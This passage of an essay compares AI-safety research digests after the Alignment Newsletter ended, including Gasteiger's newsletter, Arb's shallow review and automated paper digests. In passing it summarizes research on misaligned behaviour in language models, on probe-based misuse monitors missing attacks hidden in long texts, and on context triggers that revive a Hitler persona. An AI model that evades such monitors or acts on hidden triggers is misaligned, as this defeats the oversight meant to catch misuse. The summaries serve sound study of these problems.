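Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) told readers in *AISN #86* that the center had led the statement. The opening of the press release, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), was less frank, describing the center as joining a coalition. But the newsletter's wording still favored the campaign, because saying that the statement "highlighted Anthropic's risk-taking" treats the accusation as a fact.

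*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a disagreement among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. The center was also close to this dispute itself. Eight days after the issue, it was publicly arguing that Anthropic, which presents itself as a responsible developer, was not safe.

The center is not known to have explained how it keeps its campaigns from influencing its choice of news. Its disclosure in issue 86 comes closest, but it only helps readers judge that story, not notice stories the center left out. Reading Import AI as well would be a partial check, since Clark has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success while the center is campaigning against the company.

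## Who summarized alignment research after July 2022

In October 2022, three months after Shah's last issue, Apart Research launched a podcast and an email newsletter for its weekly digest, the ML Safety Updates. Apart, which runs AI safety hackathons, had already published seven weeks of the updates as short YouTube videos.

Apart explained that researchers were producing much more alignment work than a couple of years earlier, and that the existing digests either leaned toward certain topics or hadn't kept up. It listed the Alignment Newsletter among those digests and counted only three issues of it that year. It also thought that people who relied on effective altruist and rationalist sites were missing relevant work on cybersecurity, legislation and robustness.

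The longest item in the October 20 update was about an article by Katja Grace, who argued that the usual case for AI as an existential risk has gaps. Apart summarized her objections to each step: AI systems may not pursue goals in the relevant sense, their goals may be good enough, and superhuman intelligence may not let them overpower humanity. It also included a reply from two other researchers. Two shorter items followed, then seven of a sentence or two each and a list of fellowships and grants. Like Shah, Apart covered forum posts as well as papers, but it gave very little opinion of its own, and most items were too short to replace the original.

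Apart worried that if it stopped its newsletter, no one else would start one because Apart's had once existed. It promised to announce if the newsletter ended and to invite others to take over. It's unclear how long the updates lasted. In late 2025, a large review of the field drew on four other people's collections of links to find new research, but not on Apart's.

### One researcher's favorite papers

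Johannes Gasteiger launched *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2024) with an issue on the papers of July 2024. He had been choosing papers privately for about a year, so he also published back issues starting from September 2023. The series continued at least through April 2026.

Reletter's entry for *AI Safety at the Frontier* gives Gasteiger's tagline as "Best of AI safety research on frontier models. Obviously, subjective." At launch he covered only papers, mostly on machine learning, and left out posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He offered the series as a supplement for people who mainly followed those sites and might miss research published elsewhere. By February 2025, he was describing it as "primarily" about papers.

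The January 2026 issue has two papers of the month and five other highlights. In each entry Gasteiger explains why the problem matters, what the researchers did and found, how their work relates to earlier research, and what its weaknesses are.

One of the highlights is about whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI behaving badly. Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between aligned and misaligned actions:

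| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% |
| Removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% |

After identical further training, the models trained on text about well-behaved AI still did much better than the ordinary ones, at 9% against 34%. Gasteiger pointed out that the test used multiple-choice questions instead of measuring actual behavior, that the models were small, and that the researchers had trained each one only once. He also found it odd that, after the further training, the models given extra stories about misaligned AI became less misaligned than the ordinary ones. He still considered the main finding well supported.

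This is an explanation in Shah's sense, and it also helps the reader decide whether to believe the result, which the comments in the ML Safety Newsletter seldom do. In his first issue, Gasteiger was blunter about a paper arguing that language models represent the truth of a statement in two dimensions, one of which tracks whether the statement is negated. He was "rather sceptical", because negation is only one of many things that could affect the representation. He listed others that the researchers hadn't ruled out, such as language, style and topic.

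Gasteiger doesn't label his opinions as Shah did, though most of them come in the last paragraph of an entry. He also has a conflict of interest. His Bluesky profile says that he works on alignment science at Anthropic and that his opinions are his own (Gasteiger, 2025). Five of the seven papers in his January 2026 issue had at least one Anthropic affiliation, as did three of the seven in April, so many of his entries cover his colleagues' work. This doesn't prove favoritism, because Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, and the April issue includes a paper that casts doubt on a training technique Anthropic uses.

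### A yearly map

Larks's last review covered 2021, and Gavin Leech and his co-authors began their shallow reviews in 2023. The third, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year ending November 30, 2025. Arb Research, which runs the project with funding from Coefficient Giving, calls the review shallow because its authors aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They wanted to help readers look up half-remembered work, help new researchers see their options, and show people whom to ask for more detail.

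Larks grouped papers by organization because he was advising donors. Leech's team mostly groups them into about 70 research agendas, which are sets of projects with similar aims or methods. A typical entry covers the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. The entry explains the agenda's aim and reasoning, and lists three researchers, a critic, four funders and six pieces of work. It also includes an estimate that the equivalent of three people work on the agenda full time.

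A newcomer could quickly learn from the review who works on what, including in the mathematical areas that Shah's database barely covered. But it lists most of the work only by title and link, without the short verdicts that Larks gave. It also doesn't collate public funding figures, so a donor can't use it to compare an organization's research with its spending. Leech put his broader view of the year into a separate essay, which had grown to about 6,000 words.

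The review comes with a website and a spreadsheet, so it is the closest of the later publications to Shah's database. The main difference is that Shah's spreadsheet included summaries of the papers it listed. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the team said it was considering updating the review continuously instead of once a year.

Leech's team also searched the links that Gasteiger and Daniel Paleka had collected. Paleka has written an AI safety newsletter too, so he was probably one of the people who kept selecting research after Shah stopped.

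### Automatic digests

The Guardrail (2026) is a weekly email digest of AI safety papers. The issue for January 19–25 says that "we" reviewed 664 papers and selected ten, but it doesn't name anyone or say whether software wrote it. It looks as though software did, because four of the five main summaries break off mid-sentence, as they would if a program had cut them to a fixed length.

The top five papers all scored 9 for novelty, 8 for quality and 9.0 overall. For significance, two scored 10 and three scored 9. Scores this similar are almost useless for deciding what to read first. The comments on why each paper matters are all favorable and mention no weaknesses, with phrases such as "critical structural failure" and "crucial, culturally-grounded safety benchmark".

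The GitHub user tdteach runs a site that publishes a daily report on new papers. *Daily AI Paper Report (2026-04-30)* (2026) lists 30 papers chosen from 211 candidates. Each entry has a score, tags and a sentence on why the paper was included. A month later, one day's report drew its 30 papers from 467 candidates.

### What readers learned about January 2026

The table compares how these digests covered research from January. It uses issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter, from March, because issue 18 came out on January 20, too early to include the month's later papers.

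| Digest | Papers | Length of a main entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety at the Frontier, January | 7 | 300 words or more |
| The Guardrail, January 19–25 | 10 | about 60 words |
| ML Safety Newsletter 19 | 4 | 250 to 300 words |

The three issues covered 21 papers, and none appeared in more than one issue. This is partly because The Guardrail's issue covered only one week, while Blair could choose from work published over a longer period. But the choices also seem to reflect different ideas of what counts as important safety research. The Guardrail's top five included a safety benchmark for African languages and a way to find out which videos a model had trained on. Gasteiger's choices were mostly about preventing misuse of the most capable models and finding signs of misalignment.

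Gasteiger's readers would have learned the most detail. His papers of the month, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were about preventing harmful use of chatbots. Companies can have a second language model check every conversation, but that takes a lot of compute. Both teams instead used probes, which are small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity. A probe checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to a checker that needs more compute. In Anthropic's system, about 5.5% of traffic needed the second check, and the share of real traffic refused fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. DeepMind had found that probes trained on short texts often missed attacks hidden in long ones. A standard design missed 88% of these attacks, compared with 3% for DeepMind's best new design.

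He then compared the two systems. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model and checks both the user's message and the reply, while DeepMind's reads one layer and checks only the message. He added that neither paper discusses whether a model might learn to evade the probes during training.

The other two newsletters would have helped less. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, whose issue 68 came out on February 2, is mostly news, and Import AI covers safety research only in some issues. Clark and Gasteiger sometimes write about the same topics, as in April 2026, when both covered using AI to automate alignment research.

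### Selection, explanation or judgment

Whether anyone replaced Shah depends partly on which of his jobs mattered most. If it was selecting research, readers now have many options. Besides the automatic digests, Xerxes Dotiwalla's *AI Safety Papers* covers new work on subjects such as jailbreaks and deception probes. Reletter counts 62 issues and describes the digest as roughly weekly, which is similar to Shah's pace for most of his newsletter's run.

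Informed opinions on papers are harder to find. Gasteiger regularly gives them, but on only about seven papers a month, and Anthropic researchers worked on many of those.

Shah's readers rated his ordinary summaries above his opinions, so they may have valued a good explanation more than a list of new papers or an opinion about them. Gasteiger and Blair both write such explanations, but they cover far fewer papers than the automatic digests do.

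### Whether a digest needs forum posts

Gasteiger sensibly left out the forums because he was writing partly for people who already read them. Shah's newsletter also served people who didn't. A reader who relied on Gasteiger alone would follow experiments on language models fairly well but could miss whole areas of theory. For example, several of the ten works that Leech's team lists under agent foundations are forum posts, not papers.

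The automatic digests don't help with this, because they and Dotiwalla take their papers from arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before publication. Leech's team went through every Alignment Forum post of the year, but readers may have to wait months for the result, which gives them a link instead of a summary. Of the publications described here that started after July 2022, only Apart's updates combined forum posts and papers every week.

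### Whether one person can still follow the field

Leech's team estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year and expects that making the review by hand will eventually stop being sensible, even with AI to help. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. Most of that increase probably came from searching harder. At 20% a year, 200 links would have grown to only about 290 in two years:

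200 × 1.2² = 288

This suggests that the earlier editions missed a great deal, although they were meant to map the whole field. Even a shallow look at 70 agendas, at two hours each, takes 140 hours, or about as much work as seven to nine issues of the Alignment Newsletter in 2019. That doesn't include collecting the links or checking the draft, which the team sent to ten friends and then to 50 researchers.

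The size of the field also depends on how it is defined. The Guardrail's 664 papers a week would come to about 35,000 a year, roughly ten times the 3,300 candidate links that Leech's team collected. Nobody could read all of either set properly. Gasteiger shows that one person with a full-time job can still choose and explain a few good papers each month, but he doesn't try to cover everything, and Shah had already stopped trying to by 2021.

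### Whether software can replace an informed opinion

Both Gasteiger and tdteach's daily report covered "Conditional misalignment", a paper from April 2026, so their summaries can be compared. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. "Conditional misalignment" tests three remedies.

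The table in *Daily AI Paper Report (2026-04-30)* gives the paper a score of 95 and a one-sentence comment that safety fixes can mask the problem "behind context triggers". The comment is accurate and would help a reader decide whether to open the paper, so it is an advertisement in Shah's terms.

Gasteiger explains in the entry how the masking works. When the researchers mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the training data, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But the rate rose to 22–25% when they added instructions that resembled a coding template.

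Another remedy, inoculation prompting, means telling the model to misbehave during training so that it won't learn to do so without being told. The researchers tried this on a model trained to take on the persona of Hitler, which identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers before the remedy and about 1% afterward. But the instruction used in training brought the persona back almost every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought it back 10% of the time. Gasteiger concluded that a perfect score on the standard questions doesn't show that a remedy has worked. He also warned that the experiments were small and used only eight test questions.

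Programs can find some faults in research too. *May 29, 2026 Research Brief* (2026), from the same site as the daily report, warns under the heading "Skepticism" that some attack rates came from a simulated setting and might be lower or more variable in the real world, as a good reviewer would.

In 2025, Leech's team used language models to filter and sort links, but found that they systematically left out relevant work, so people went through the filtered links again by hand. The team also tried having AI reorganize the list of agendas and was unimpressed by the results. After publication, a commenter pointed out that three works listed under the research company AE Studio had correct links but invented titles, and that a supposed critique didn't exist. The team told another reader that it had written the review itself and had used language models only for certain tasks, which it had described.

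Models have improved since then, so these mistakes are weak evidence about what an automatic digest could do now. Some of the faults also have little to do with model quality. Anyone who had read The Guardrail's January issue before it went out would have noticed the unfinished sentences. Shah's readers knew who had written each opinion and could allow for his views, and authors could often correct him before publication. An anonymous digest with better summaries would still lack both checks.
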